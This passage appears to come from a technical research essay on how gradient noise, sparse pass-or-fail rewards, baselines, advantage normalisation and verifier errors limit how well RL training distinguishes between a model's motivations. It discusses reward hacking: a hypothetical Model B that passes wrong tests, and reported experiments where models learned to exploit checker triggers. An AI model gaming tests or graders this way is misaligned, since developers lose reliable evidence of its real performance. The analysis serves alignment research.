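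For batches much smaller than the noise scale, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per update. At the noise scale an update achieves half of what a noiseless one would, and far above it extra examples are mostly wasted. Over a full run, the number of updates $S$ and the number of examples $E$ needed to reach a given performance obey

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\Big)\Big(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\Big)=1.$$

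The critical batch size is the ratio $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. A run at this batch size needs twice the minimum number of training examples, $E_{\min}$, and twice the minimum number of optimization steps, $S_{\min}$. In their experiments, the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude.

### The temperature of training

McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale also depends on the learning rate and batch size, mainly through a quantity they call the temperature. For plain gradient descent with small batches, the temperature is approximately $\epsilon/B$, the learning rate divided by the batch size. At a high temperature, the parameters take large, noisy steps and stay some way up the walls of the valley around a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is large. At a low temperature, they settle near the bottom, where the gradient is small. The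 noise scale is therefore inversely proportional to the temperature. When they briefly cut the temperature by a factor of 16 while training an image classifier and a language model, the noise scale rose by a factor of 16, then returned to roughly its old value after they restored the settings.

Their toy model for this effect also gives a simple expression for slack. Take a loss $L = \tfrac12\theta^{T}K\theta$ with its minimum at zero. After long training the parameters are scattered around the minimum with a covariance $M$ that satisfies $MK + KM = (\epsilon/B)\Sigma$. Taking the trace of both sides gives the average loss above the minimum:

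$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(KM) = \frac{\epsilon}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma).$$

No amount of training at that temperature removes this excess. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size halves the excess but doubles the measured noise scale, so slack and the noise scale can move in opposite directions. The model applies to a fixed valley and a run long enough to settle in it, so it poorly describes a policy that is still improving quickly.

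### Supervised learning and games in 2018

McCandlish and colleagues measured the simple noise scale on supervised tasks, seven Atari games, and Dota 2, a strategy game in which two teams of five heroes fight. They also used a version of Dota with one hero on each side.

| Task | Unit | Early in training | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | images | 50 | 900 |
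| ImageNet (photographs) | images | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Billion Word (language model) | tokens | 1,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari | frames | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota, one against one | frames | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota, five against five | frames | 100,000 | 24 million |

Their text gives the noise scale of the five-against-five game as at least 10 million, and they suspected that it was higher than in the smaller game because the situations were more varied. They had expected complex reinforcement-learning tasks to be noisier in general, because the environment is random and it is hard to tell which action earned a reward. The Dota figures fit that expectation. The Atari figures overlap with those for image classification, so they do not show that reinforcement learning is noisier.

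Comparisons between rows are also unreliable because the units differ. An ImageNet image is a separate example with its own label, but a Dota frame is one moment in a game, and neighboring frames show nearly the same situation and lead to much the same later rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) puts a game at about 20,000 decisions. If each frame in the table is one decision, 24 million frames amount to only 1,200 complete games. The ratio of 24 million to 30,000 therefore doesn't mean that Dota is 800 times noisier than ImageNet. The Billion Word figure also depends on the unit, because the text came in sequences of 20 tokens, which makes 150,000 tokens only 7,500 sequences.

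Large batches can average out much of this noise. The noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times that for Atari, but McCandlish and colleagues remark that training a Dota agent did not take proportionally more updates. The gain from larger batches is limited, however. Berner and colleagues found that early in training, an eightfold increase in batch size, from about 123,000 to 983,000 timesteps, made learning only about 2.5 times as fast. By the 2018 formula, that speedup corresponds to a noise scale of about 270,000 timesteps, the same order of magnitude as the table's early figure for the full game. This estimate is rough because Berner and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each batch size.

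### Language models in reinforcement learning and pre-training

One can look for noise without measuring $\Sigma$ directly, because noise lengthens the estimated gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}|G_{\mathrm{est}}|^2 = |G|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}.$$

The length of the gradient estimate falls as $B^{-1/2}$ with batch size $B$ when noise dominates (a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot), but hardly changes when the signal dominates.

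Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems. They sampled eight responses per prompt and varied the number of prompts per update. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts, the gradient norm fell with a log-log slope of −0.468, close to the −0.5 expected from pure noise, so the gradient was still mostly noise even at 8,192 responses per batch. The norm fell more slowly at larger sizes. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts reduced it to 0.823 of its previous value, whereas pure noise would have reduced it to 0.707.

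With 0.823, the formula gives a noise scale of about 30,000 responses, which would also produce a slope of about −0.46 over the smaller batches. The agreement may be partly luck, because the gradient norm is what Li and colleagues call an indirect proxy for variance, and their runs used different learning rates and so passed through different policies. For their PPO runs on another model, the same calculation gives about 1,200 responses from the largest two batches and about 14,000 from the smaller ones.

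A comparable figure for pre-training would help to test Carlsmith's guess that pre-training leaves less slack. The Billion Word measurement is old and comes from a small recurrent network. More recent work measures the critical batch size instead. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, argues that gradient noise can serve as a proxy for it only under strong assumptions. It proposes restarting training from a checkpoint with various batch sizes and finding the largest that still reaches the same loss after the same number of tokens. The critical batch size starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off, with a similar trend in models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the simple noise scale can be orders of magnitude smaller than the directly measured critical batch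 size and can follow a different trend over training.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier fitted rule in which the critical batch size is $22.91\,D^{0.47}$ tokens for a run of $D$ tokens. This is about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. If the responses in Li's experiment averaged 1,000 tokens, 8,192 of them would contain 8.2 million tokens, twice the critical batch size for the longer run. But the two counts are not comparable, because the 1,000 tokens of a response share one score. Neither count measures the noise in a comparison between two motivations, so Carlsmith's guess remains untested here.

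### Longer tasks

Wei and colleagues measured gradient noise directly on two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, where a small network swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a jointed figure run. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with one reward at the end. The researchers approximated the true gradient with a reference gradient from about two million trajectories (complete attempts at the task).

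As the horizon grew from 5 to 25 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 1,949 to 4,032 trajectories in HalfCheetah, and from 13 to 447 to 533 in Pendulum. The increase was far from linear. In HalfCheetah, making the horizon five times longer raised the noise scale more than thirteenfold, but making it another eight times longer only doubled it. The linear bound on the noise scale assumes that the true gradient does not shrink as the task gets longer, and in these experiments the gradient's squared length grew. The variance of plain REINFORCE did grow almost linearly in HalfCheetah, at about 2% of the bound for all three horizons.

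A noise scale $\nu$ also determines how well an update points in the right direction. Wei and colleagues approximate the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient as

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the estimator's average and the true gradient. An estimator whose average points exactly the right way has $c = 1$. With $\nu = 4{,}032$, the expected cosine is 0.125 for a batch of 64 trajectories, 0.45 for 1,024 and 0.97 for 65,536. The approximation worked well in HalfCheetah, with a median error of 0.003.

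### Baselines and critics

Subtracting a baseline removes noise that comes from the average level of the reward. Suppose 90% of responses pass. Without a baseline, every passing response gets a coefficient of 1, and the update reinforces whatever that response happened to contain. With a baseline of 0.9, a pass gets 0.1 and a failure gets −0.9. In the one-parameter model, leaving out the baseline replaces $\sigma^2$ in the detection threshold with $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the average reward. In this example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.09 and $\mu^2$ is 0.81, so detection takes ten times as many responses without the baseline. Wei and colleagues measured a much larger effect at the start of training on the shortest Pendulum task, where the noise scale was about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with GRPO's baseline.

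A baseline should not depend on the response it is applied to, but GRPO's group mean does because it includes that response's reward. If the advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation, this dependence scales the average gradient by $1 - 1/G$ without changing its direction. Choi and colleagues avoid the dependence by sampling two responses per prompt and predicting each one's baseline from the model's internal states while it generates the other. This method needs fewer responses per prompt than GRPO, so a batch can cover more prompts.

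PPO's value network, also called a critic, adds no bias when it serves only as a baseline. PPO can also bootstrap, meaning that it replaces part of the actual outcome with the critic's prediction of the reward still to come. In the extreme case, the advantage of a single step is

$$\hat A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for that step and $V$ is the critic's prediction before and after it (with no discounting). Chance events later in the response no longer affect the estimate, which lowers the variance. If the critic is wrong, though, the average gradient is wrong too.

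Larger batches reduce variance but not this bias. In the cosine formula, bias lowers $c$, the limit that the cosine approaches as the batch grows. In an invented example, an estimator that bootstraps has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, and one that does not has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}032$. With 64 trajectories, the bootstrapping estimator has the higher cosine, 0.20 compared with 0.125. The two cosines are equal at about 4,400 trajectories, and with 65,536 the bootstrapping estimator has the lower cosine, 0.79 compared with 0.97.

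Training results for language models broadly match this account. On mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues found that the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With 1,024 and 4,096 responses, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO, and the version that relied most on its critic fell behind. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. Each of these terminal results comes from a single training run. Wei and colleagues measured $c$ and $\nu$ only in the control tasks, so bias is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the language-model results.

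A critic's bias can favour one motivation over another. Suppose the critic predicts too high a score whenever a coding response starts to discuss what the tests will check. An algorithm that bootstraps from the critic then reinforces starting that discussion, even when the finished code passes no more often. The critic also learns from final scores, which may correct the error. Until then, the error acts like a systematic error in the reward, and extra samples reinforce the behaviour further.

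### From a noisy gradient to slack

Training can still select for reward when each update has a cosine of only 0.125 with the true gradient, because the part of the update perpendicular to the gradient is random and partly cancels across batches. If 100 such updates have equal length and the true gradient barely changes in the meantime, the parts along the gradient add up to 12.5 update lengths, while the random parts add up to only about 10. The total movement then has a cosine of about 0.78 with the true gradient, the same as for a single batch of 6,400 trajectories.

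Li and colleagues observed this averaging in experiments with a language model. The model reached a target score of 77% on two mathematics competitions in 120 updates with 128 prompts per update, and in 15 updates with 1,024 prompts per update. Both runs used 122,880 responses, so many noisy updates achieved as much as a few cleaner ones. This requires a learning rate suited to the batch size. Li and colleagues raised the rate with the square root of the batch size, and when they doubled the batch without changing the rate, the model needed 67% more responses. The target was also average performance, which many responses in every batch help to improve. A small gap between two motivations needs far more averaging, and the gap must last long enough for that averaging to happen.

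The noise scale of the whole gradient does not indicate how much averaging that gap needs. For a particular direction, given by a unit vector $u$, the relevant quantity is

$$\nu_u = \frac{u^{T}\Sigma u}{(u^{T}G)^2}.$$

A gradient with a total length of 1 and an overall noise scale of 4,032 can include both a direction with a signal of 0.01 and a variance of 0.004, which has a noise scale of 40, and a direction with a signal of 0.001 and a variance of 4, which has a noise scale of 4 million. McCandlish and colleagues caution that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. To estimate slack between two motivations, a researcher would first have to find the direction that separates them in a real model, then measure the signal and variance along it.

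The whole-gradient figure is especially misleading late in training. As a policy approaches its best achievable performance, the true gradient shrinks, so the noise scale grows even if the variance stays the same. A very high value may therefore mean that training has already removed most of the behaviour that lowers reward. Wei and colleagues excluded checkpoints from after performance levelled off because the noise scale is inflated there.

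Long tasks may still increase slack, because they reduce the number of trajectories a developer can run. The largest terminal-task runs in that study made 200 updates with 2,048 trajectories each, or 409,600 trajectories in total. If about half of the attempts succeed, a run of that size can resolve a reward gap of about 0.0016 between two equally common motivations, or about 0.025 if one motivation drives only one attempt in a thousand. For the hypothetical run of 8.2 million responses, those gaps were 0.00035 and 0.0055.

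## Sparse rewards and how little one episode tells the learner

However long an attempt takes, a pass-or-fail score has only two possible values. Information theory measures what such a score can convey in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If responses pass at a rate $q$, a score conveys on average

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of 1% the average is about 0.08 bits. A pass then carries 6.6 bits because it is so unexpected, but it happens once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries only 0.014.

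Supervised training supplies a target at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the most a model can learn from this at about 16 bits per token when it is untrained, and about 3 bits for most of pre-training, when it can already predict much of the text. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning response of more than 10,000 tokens with one pass-or-fail score yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a task that takes a million tokens yields less than a millionth of a bit per token. These numbers are upper limits, as the essay notes, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training.

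### The information argument and a reply

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives the argument a precise form. The REINFORCE update from one response is the product $SA$, where $S$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability and $A$ is the advantage. The learner can compute $S$ without knowing anything about the reward function $R$, so all the new information about $R$ comes through $A$:

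$$I(SA;\,R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A).$$

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much the update reduces uncertainty about $R$, given everything earlier in training. For a pass-or-fail score, the right side is at most about one bit, regardless of model size. If the starting policy never earns reward, the right side is zero.

Thinking Machines predicted from this limit that reinforcement learning would need very few trainable parameters. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits. The run used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Even the smallest version had 3 million trainable parameters, and it performed as well as training the whole model. That result supports the claim about capacity but doesn't show how fast a model learns. Thinking Machines notes that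 the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since an algorithm that learns to predict its environment could extract more from each episode.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports 60 small runs on a toy task that tests learning speed. The model has to memorise a random number between 1 and $N$. A supervised target reveals the number at once, while a right-or-wrong score rules out only one number per wrong guess. With $N = 1{,}024$, the target carries 10 bits and the score of a first guess carries about 0.01. The results agreed with the predicted gap, but the task differs from ordinary text in that every bit of the target matters.

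Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten steps, which is hard to explain given how few bits a reward carries. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative post, argues that those few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in a text concern wording that has no effect on success. The post notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning has a target at every token.

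*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument and offers some evidence. It argues that the features that help a response succeed go with high scores across samples, so their effects add up, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. A supervised target doesn't mark which tokens mattered, so the model has to store them all. With only 13 parameters trained in a model of 7 billion, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, and supervised training raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, the results were 95% and 84%. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised solutions did not come from the model itself, and pre-training for this family of models may have included similar problems. *Tina* (2025) suggests that LoRA training mainly adapts a model to the format of good reasoning,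 so the model may also have had little to learn.

### How many of the bits concern motivation

A bit about success is not a bit about motivation. Suppose the two motivations are equally common and pass 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The score then carries a full bit, but the mutual information between the score and the motivation behind the response is only 0.00007 bits. For a small gap $\Delta$ it is approximately

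$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{2\ln 2\;\sigma^2},$$

where $p$ is again the share of responses from motivation B and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward. Multiplying by the detection threshold $N$ gives 0.72 bits, whatever the gap. So training can detect a difference once it has gathered about three-quarters of a bit on that particular question, and the total number of bits about success hardly matters.

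Most supervised bits are no more useful for telling the two motivations apart, because a model would close the same brackets and import the same libraries under either one. A token is evidence about motivation only if its probability differs between the two. But a few tokens can be very informative. For example, a programmer in a demonstration might notice a wrong test, tell the user about it and follow the instructions anyway. If Model A would write that remark half the time and Model B one time in twenty, the remark favours A by a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. That is as much as 46,000 of the pass-or-fail scores above provide. A dataset without such examples may provide almost no evidence about motivation. Carlsmith's guess that pre-training leaves less slack is therefore most plausible for motivations that show up in the text. Even then, a model can learn to write the remark without acquiring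 the motivation behind it.

### Groups with equal scores

When all responses in a GRPO group score the same, each has zero advantage and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. At a pass rate of 1%, all 16 responses in a group of 16 fail with probability $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%.

| Pass rate | Bits per score | Groups of 16 with equal scores | Average passes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
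| 50% | 1 | 0.003% | 8 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% | 0.016 |

Pass rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% give the same bits per score as 10%, 1% and 0.1% respectively, and the same share of groups in which all scores are equal. At the high pass rates, however, these groups nearly always consist of all passes instead of all failures.

Prompts on which every sampled response fails are common. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses to each of 1,000 problems from a mathematics dataset. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved 34% of the problems, and one with 7 billion never solved 25.8%. Some of these problems were probably within reach, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

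Zhang and colleagues also relate the pass rate to the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, meaning the squared length of its average divided by its variance. For $N$ responses to one prompt, with $N$ at least 3 and a pass rate below 25% or above 75%, they give the bound

$$\mathrm{SNR} < 4N\,q(1-q).$$

With 16 responses at a pass rate of 1%, this is 0.63, so there is more noise than signal. In September 2025, the preprint received a notice that it contains an issue under investigation and that its results may change.

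A short argument supports the same conclusion independently, at least when the baseline is the exact pass rate. The gradient $S$ averages to zero over all responses, so the true policy gradient equals $q$ times the average of $S$ among passing responses. Its squared length is at most $q^2m$, where $m$ is the average squared length of $S$ among those responses. Passing responses alone contribute $q(1-q)^2m$ to the mean square of a single-response estimate. For pass rates below about 38%, it follows that

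$$\mathrm{SNR} \le \frac{Nq}{(1-q)^2-q},$$

which is close to $Nq$ when $q$ is small. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore cannot be much larger than the average number of passes in the group, which is 0.16 in this example. When nearly everything passes, the number of failures sets the limit in the same way.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much the policy should improve. The bound depends on the variance of success on a task, which is largest at a pass rate of 50%.

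### What filtering changes

These results give developers a reason to skip prompts that are too easy or too hard. Zhang and colleagues first sample four to eight responses per prompt. They drop the prompt if all of them pass or all fail, and otherwise sample more, for a total of 24 in their experiments. Their models generally reached a given accuracy two to six times faster. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* reports gains of up to 12% in less than half the training steps of standard GRPO. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2026) start with easier tasks because a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn anything from a pass-or-fail reward.

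Filtering can make a reward gap much easier to detect. Late in training in the coding example, 99% of responses pass on ordinary prompts. If the two motivations are equally common, 25% of responses pass on prompts with a wrong test. Screening with eight responses keeps 90% of the wrong-test prompts but only 8% of the ordinary ones. The share of wrong-test prompts in the training batch therefore rises from 2% to 19%, and the reward gap within the batch grows almost tenfold.

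Early in training, the same filter can hide the gap. Suppose half the responses pass on ordinary prompts and B drives only one response in a hundred, which makes the pass rate on wrong tests 0.5%. A full group of 24 would include at least one pass on 11% of the wrong-test prompts, but the eight screening responses would include one on only 4%, so the filter discards about two-thirds of the groups that would have favoured B.

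Zhang and colleagues argue that filtering doesn't change the goal of training, because the filtered objective still rises with every prompt's pass rate and is highest when all prompts pass every time. In the coding example, that goal includes passing the wrong tests. If training stops before reaching that point, the model may end up with quite different motivations depending on the filter.

### Differences that a pass-or-fail score hides

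If the difference between two motivations never changes whether a response passes, the reward gap between them is zero. One model may write clear code because it wants the user to understand it, and another may write convoluted code that it knows the tests will accept, but if both always pass, they earn the same reward. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, describe the same problem in search agents. An agent that goes straight to the answer and one that reaches it after several useless searches receive identical advantages, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

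More samples will not resolve such a tie, though chance can still shift the balance between the motivations during a finite run.

Pass-or-fail scoring also makes differences harder to detect, even when it does not hide them completely. Suppose the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and motivation B raises quality by 0.02. If the two motivations are equally common and the reward is the quality itself, detecting the difference takes 10,000 responses. With a pass mark at average quality, it takes about 16,000. With a pass mark that only 1% of responses reach, it takes about 140,000, because a slight improvement rarely lifts a response past the mark.

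### Dividing by the standard deviation

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a small difference in reward can count as much as a large one. If half of a group scores 0.50 and half 0.51, the mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The update is the same as it would be if the two halves had scored 0 and 1.

This happens only when nothing else in the group varies. If the scores also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.01 becomes a difference in advantage of only 0.05. When every group has that spread, dividing by the standard deviation scales signal and noise equally, so the detection threshold doesn't change.

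The division helps when some groups vary much less than others. Suppose that on one prompt in ten, scores differ only because B scores 0.01 higher than A, while on the other nine they vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 for reasons unrelated to motivation. Without the division, the average gap across all prompts is 0.001, and detecting it takes about 900,000 responses when the motivations are equally common. With the division, B gets +1 and A gets −1 on the low-variation prompts, so the average gap is 0.2 and detecting it takes about 100 responses, provided the groups are large. The division can therefore turn a tiny but consistent preference in the scoring into a strong selection pressure.

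The same division also amplifies meaningless differences. Two equally good answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 by chance also receive −1 and +1. Wei and colleagues found this problem in Pendulum, a simulated control task, with episodes of 25 actions. Across groups, the 95th percentile of the spread of scores within a group was 22 times the 5th early in training and 657 times later. Starting positions where the outcome barely varied received as much weight as those with the most left to learn, and GRPO fell behind a version without the division. The two versions scored nearly the same in the other control settings, including a five-action Pendulum task where the ratio reached 300,000 but even the smallest batches were enough to learn the task.

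Pass-or-fail scores limit the effect. In a group of up to 16 with at least one pass and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of such groups by at most a factor of about two. A small gap in pass rates appears as an occasional extra pass rather than a small difference between scores, so 0.50 and 0.51 can become −1 and +1 only when scores are graded.

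Evidence from language models is limited. *Tina* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. Their best average scores were almost identical, at 49.45% and 49.53%. Dr. GRPO reached its best score after 17% of a pass through the data and GRPO after 57%, but this is a single comparison.

### Lucky successes

With pass-or-fail scores, the GRPO advantage of a passing response depends only on the numbers of passes $n^+$ and failures $n^-$ in its group:

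$$A^+ = \sqrt{n^-/n^+}.$$

GRPO gives a lone success among 16 attempts a weight of 3.87, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group. Wang and colleagues use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of this weight that comes from guessing. In one of their examples, a model that works out the answer to a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random passes 32.5% of the time. Guesses account for 69% of those passes, and GRPO reinforces them as strongly as the answers the model worked out.

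Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for only part of this difference. Subtracting the mean alone would give the lone success 0.94 and a success in the evenly split group 0.5, a ratio of 1.9. The division raises that ratio to 3.9.

Wang and colleagues propose giving every passing response the same advantage and scaling the advantages of failing responses so that the two sides balance. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks was 36.6%, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. Almost all of the gain came from benchmarks with a small set of possible answers, where the average rose from 38.5% to 43.1%. Dr. GRPO scored the same as GRPO, so removing the division alone did not raise average accuracy. DAPO, a GRPO variant that also discards groups with equal scores, reached 36.3%, only slightly below the new method.

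They also warn that guessing matters in ordinary mathematics training, because 56% of the problems in one common dataset have short answers from a limited range. But a random guess succeeds less than 5% of the time on nearly all of those problems, and about 1.5% across the dataset, according to their own figures. A model's guesses may be better than random.

How a heavily weighted success affects the learner's motivations depends on why the response succeeded. If it succeeded by luck, the update reinforces whichever motivation happened to be active, and the extra weight adds noise. But if the prompt's test is wrong, only responses driven by motivation B can pass, so the extra weight speeds up selection for B.

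### Partial credit, step-level rewards and rubrics

Developers can also make the reward itself more informative, for instance by giving partial credit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

A reward that carries more information about success does not always carry more about motivation. Suppose each coding task has 20 tests, and one of them is wrong on 2% of prompts. If a response must pass every test, Model B gains half a point on those prompts and the overall gap is 0.01. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the wrong test is worth 0.05 and the gap falls to 0.0005. With a standard deviation of 0.2 in the scores, the detection threshold rises from 10,000 responses to 640,000, so partial credit has created slack. Dividing by the standard deviation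 of the scores within each prompt can remove it. If all responses to the affected prompts pass the other 19 tests, scores of 0.95 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 1, and the threshold is about 7,500.

Step-level rewards, or process rewards, score parts of a response as they occur. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) defines them for the task of finding a route through a network. An outcome reward gives 1 point at the end if the whole route is valid. The process reward gives a point for reaching the target and deducts one for each step between places that have no connection. A mistake at the third step lowers the score at that step, and the model can learn from a route that fails overall. Process rewards separate two motivations only if they lead to steps that score differently, so they can't distinguish motivations that both produce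 valid steps.

Written feedback can carry even more information. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a model learns to write prompts for another model and receives written critiques of earlier failures. With the critiques, training converged in less than half as many steps. The paper attributes the faster convergence to the information in the critiques, but it assumes that they contain much more information and does not measure how much.

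Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, reports that reinforcement learning with few trainable parameters often gives poor results because the reward is sparse. This is in some tension with the success of Morris and colleagues. To address the sparsity, Bridgewater first trains a larger-capacity teacher, then trains a small student to match the teacher's predictions at every token of the student's own responses. The student can also pick up habits of the teacher that never affected its reward.

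A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. Ten yes-or-no criteria can give the learner up to 10 bits if it receives each result separately, but at most about 3.5 if it receives only the number met. The content of the criteria matters more for motivation than the number of bits. In the coding example with a single pass-or-fail reward, the trainers could add a criterion that the response must tell the user about any test that contradicts the instructions. If Model A always does this and Model B never does, a criterion worth a tenth of a point reduces B's lead on those prompts from 0.5 to 0.4, and one worth more than half a point would make training favour A.

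## Random errors in the reward

A grader can get a single pass-or-fail verdict wrong, and one that checks ten criteria has ten chances to make a mistake. Some errors only slow training, while others teach the model to produce whatever causes the errors.

### Random and systematic error

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers that make mistakes. It calls an error random if its probability depends on the reward the response should have received and on nothing else about the prompt or response. Suppose a testing server crashes during one run in twenty and records a failure each time. Every correct program runs the same risk, however it is written, so the error is random. But a checker that compares text may reject the answer "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". That error is systematic because it depends on the format of the answer, and a model can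 avoid it by writing fractions.

Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi review, introduced errors of both kinds into a checker for arithmetic tasks. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. When it accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger "python", the trained model solved only 0.6% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. With the opening word "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

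The damage in these experiments tracked the product of how often the model produced the trigger at the start and how much advantage the trigger gave. When $p$ is small, the slope $p(1-p)\Delta$ in the two-motivation model is approximately the same product, $p\Delta$.

Some systematic errors, such as a wrong answer in an answer key, depend on the prompt rather than the response. A model can exploit such an error only if it can guess the wrong answer in the key, as Model B sometimes does with the wrong tests in the coding example.

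### How random error shrinks a reward gap

Let $f$ now stand for the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier passes a response that should fail, and $m$ for the false-negative rate, the chance that it fails a response that should pass. Write $c=1$ for a response that should pass and $c=0$ for one that should fail. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = f(1-c) + (1-m)c = f + (1-f-m)\,c.$$

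If B's responses should pass at rate $s_B$ and A's at rate $s_A$, their average rewards are $f + Js_B$ and $f + Js_A$, where $J = 1-f-m$. The constant $f$ cancels, and the gap that training sees is

$$J(s_B - s_A) = J\Delta.$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index, which is unrelated to the expected reward $J(\pi)$. In the coding example, a response "should pass" if it satisfies the tests as written, including the wrong ones. Random error therefore also shrinks Model B's advantage on the wrong tests, which protects Model A.

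With $f = 0.2$ and $m = 0.3$, $J$ is 0.5, so a gap of 0.01 shrinks to 0.005. If half of the responses should pass, 45% actually pass, so the spread of the rewards hardly changes. The detection threshold $N$ grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises about fourfold, from 10,000 responses to 39,600.

Real verifiers can have error rates this high. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, which gives a $J$ of 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, for a $J$ of 0.90. Some of these errors are systematic, though, so $J$ only partly describes them.

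The increase is fourfold only when about half of the responses should pass. For three verifiers with $J = 0.5$, the table shows how many times more responses training needs than with an error-free verifier.

| False positives | False negatives | 1% should pass | 50% should pass | 99% should pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 66 | 4 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 101 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 101 |

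False positives are especially harmful on hard prompts because they far outnumber the few real passes. If the true pass rate is 1%, a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers produces about 50 false passes for each real one. On easy prompts, false negatives similarly outnumber the few real failures.

Random error can strengthen selection if it affects one part of the reward more than another. In an earlier variant of the coding example, the wrong tests favoured Model B by 0.01 and reviewers on other prompts favoured Model A by 0.009, which left a gap of 0.001 in Model B's favour and a threshold of 1 million responses. If the reviewers' verdicts have $J = 0.5$ and the tests make no random errors, the gap grows to 0.0055 and the threshold falls to about 33,000. If the tests have $J = 0.5$ and the reviewers make no random errors, the gap is $0.005 - 0.009 = -0.004$, and training favours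 Model A.

### Competition between reasoning modes

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether verifier errors only slow training or can change its outcome. They consider one prompt at a time and sort the possible responses into reasoning modes, which are recurring ways of tackling the problem. Some modes lead to correct answers and others to wrong ones, and training shifts probability among them.

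They show that GRPO, averaged over many samples, follows a form of replicator dynamics. This is a model of natural selection in which a type becomes more common if its fitness exceeds the population average. If mode $i$ has probability $p_i$ and fitness $F_i$, its rate of change is

$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(F_i - \bar F), \qquad \bar F = \sum_j p_j F_j.$$

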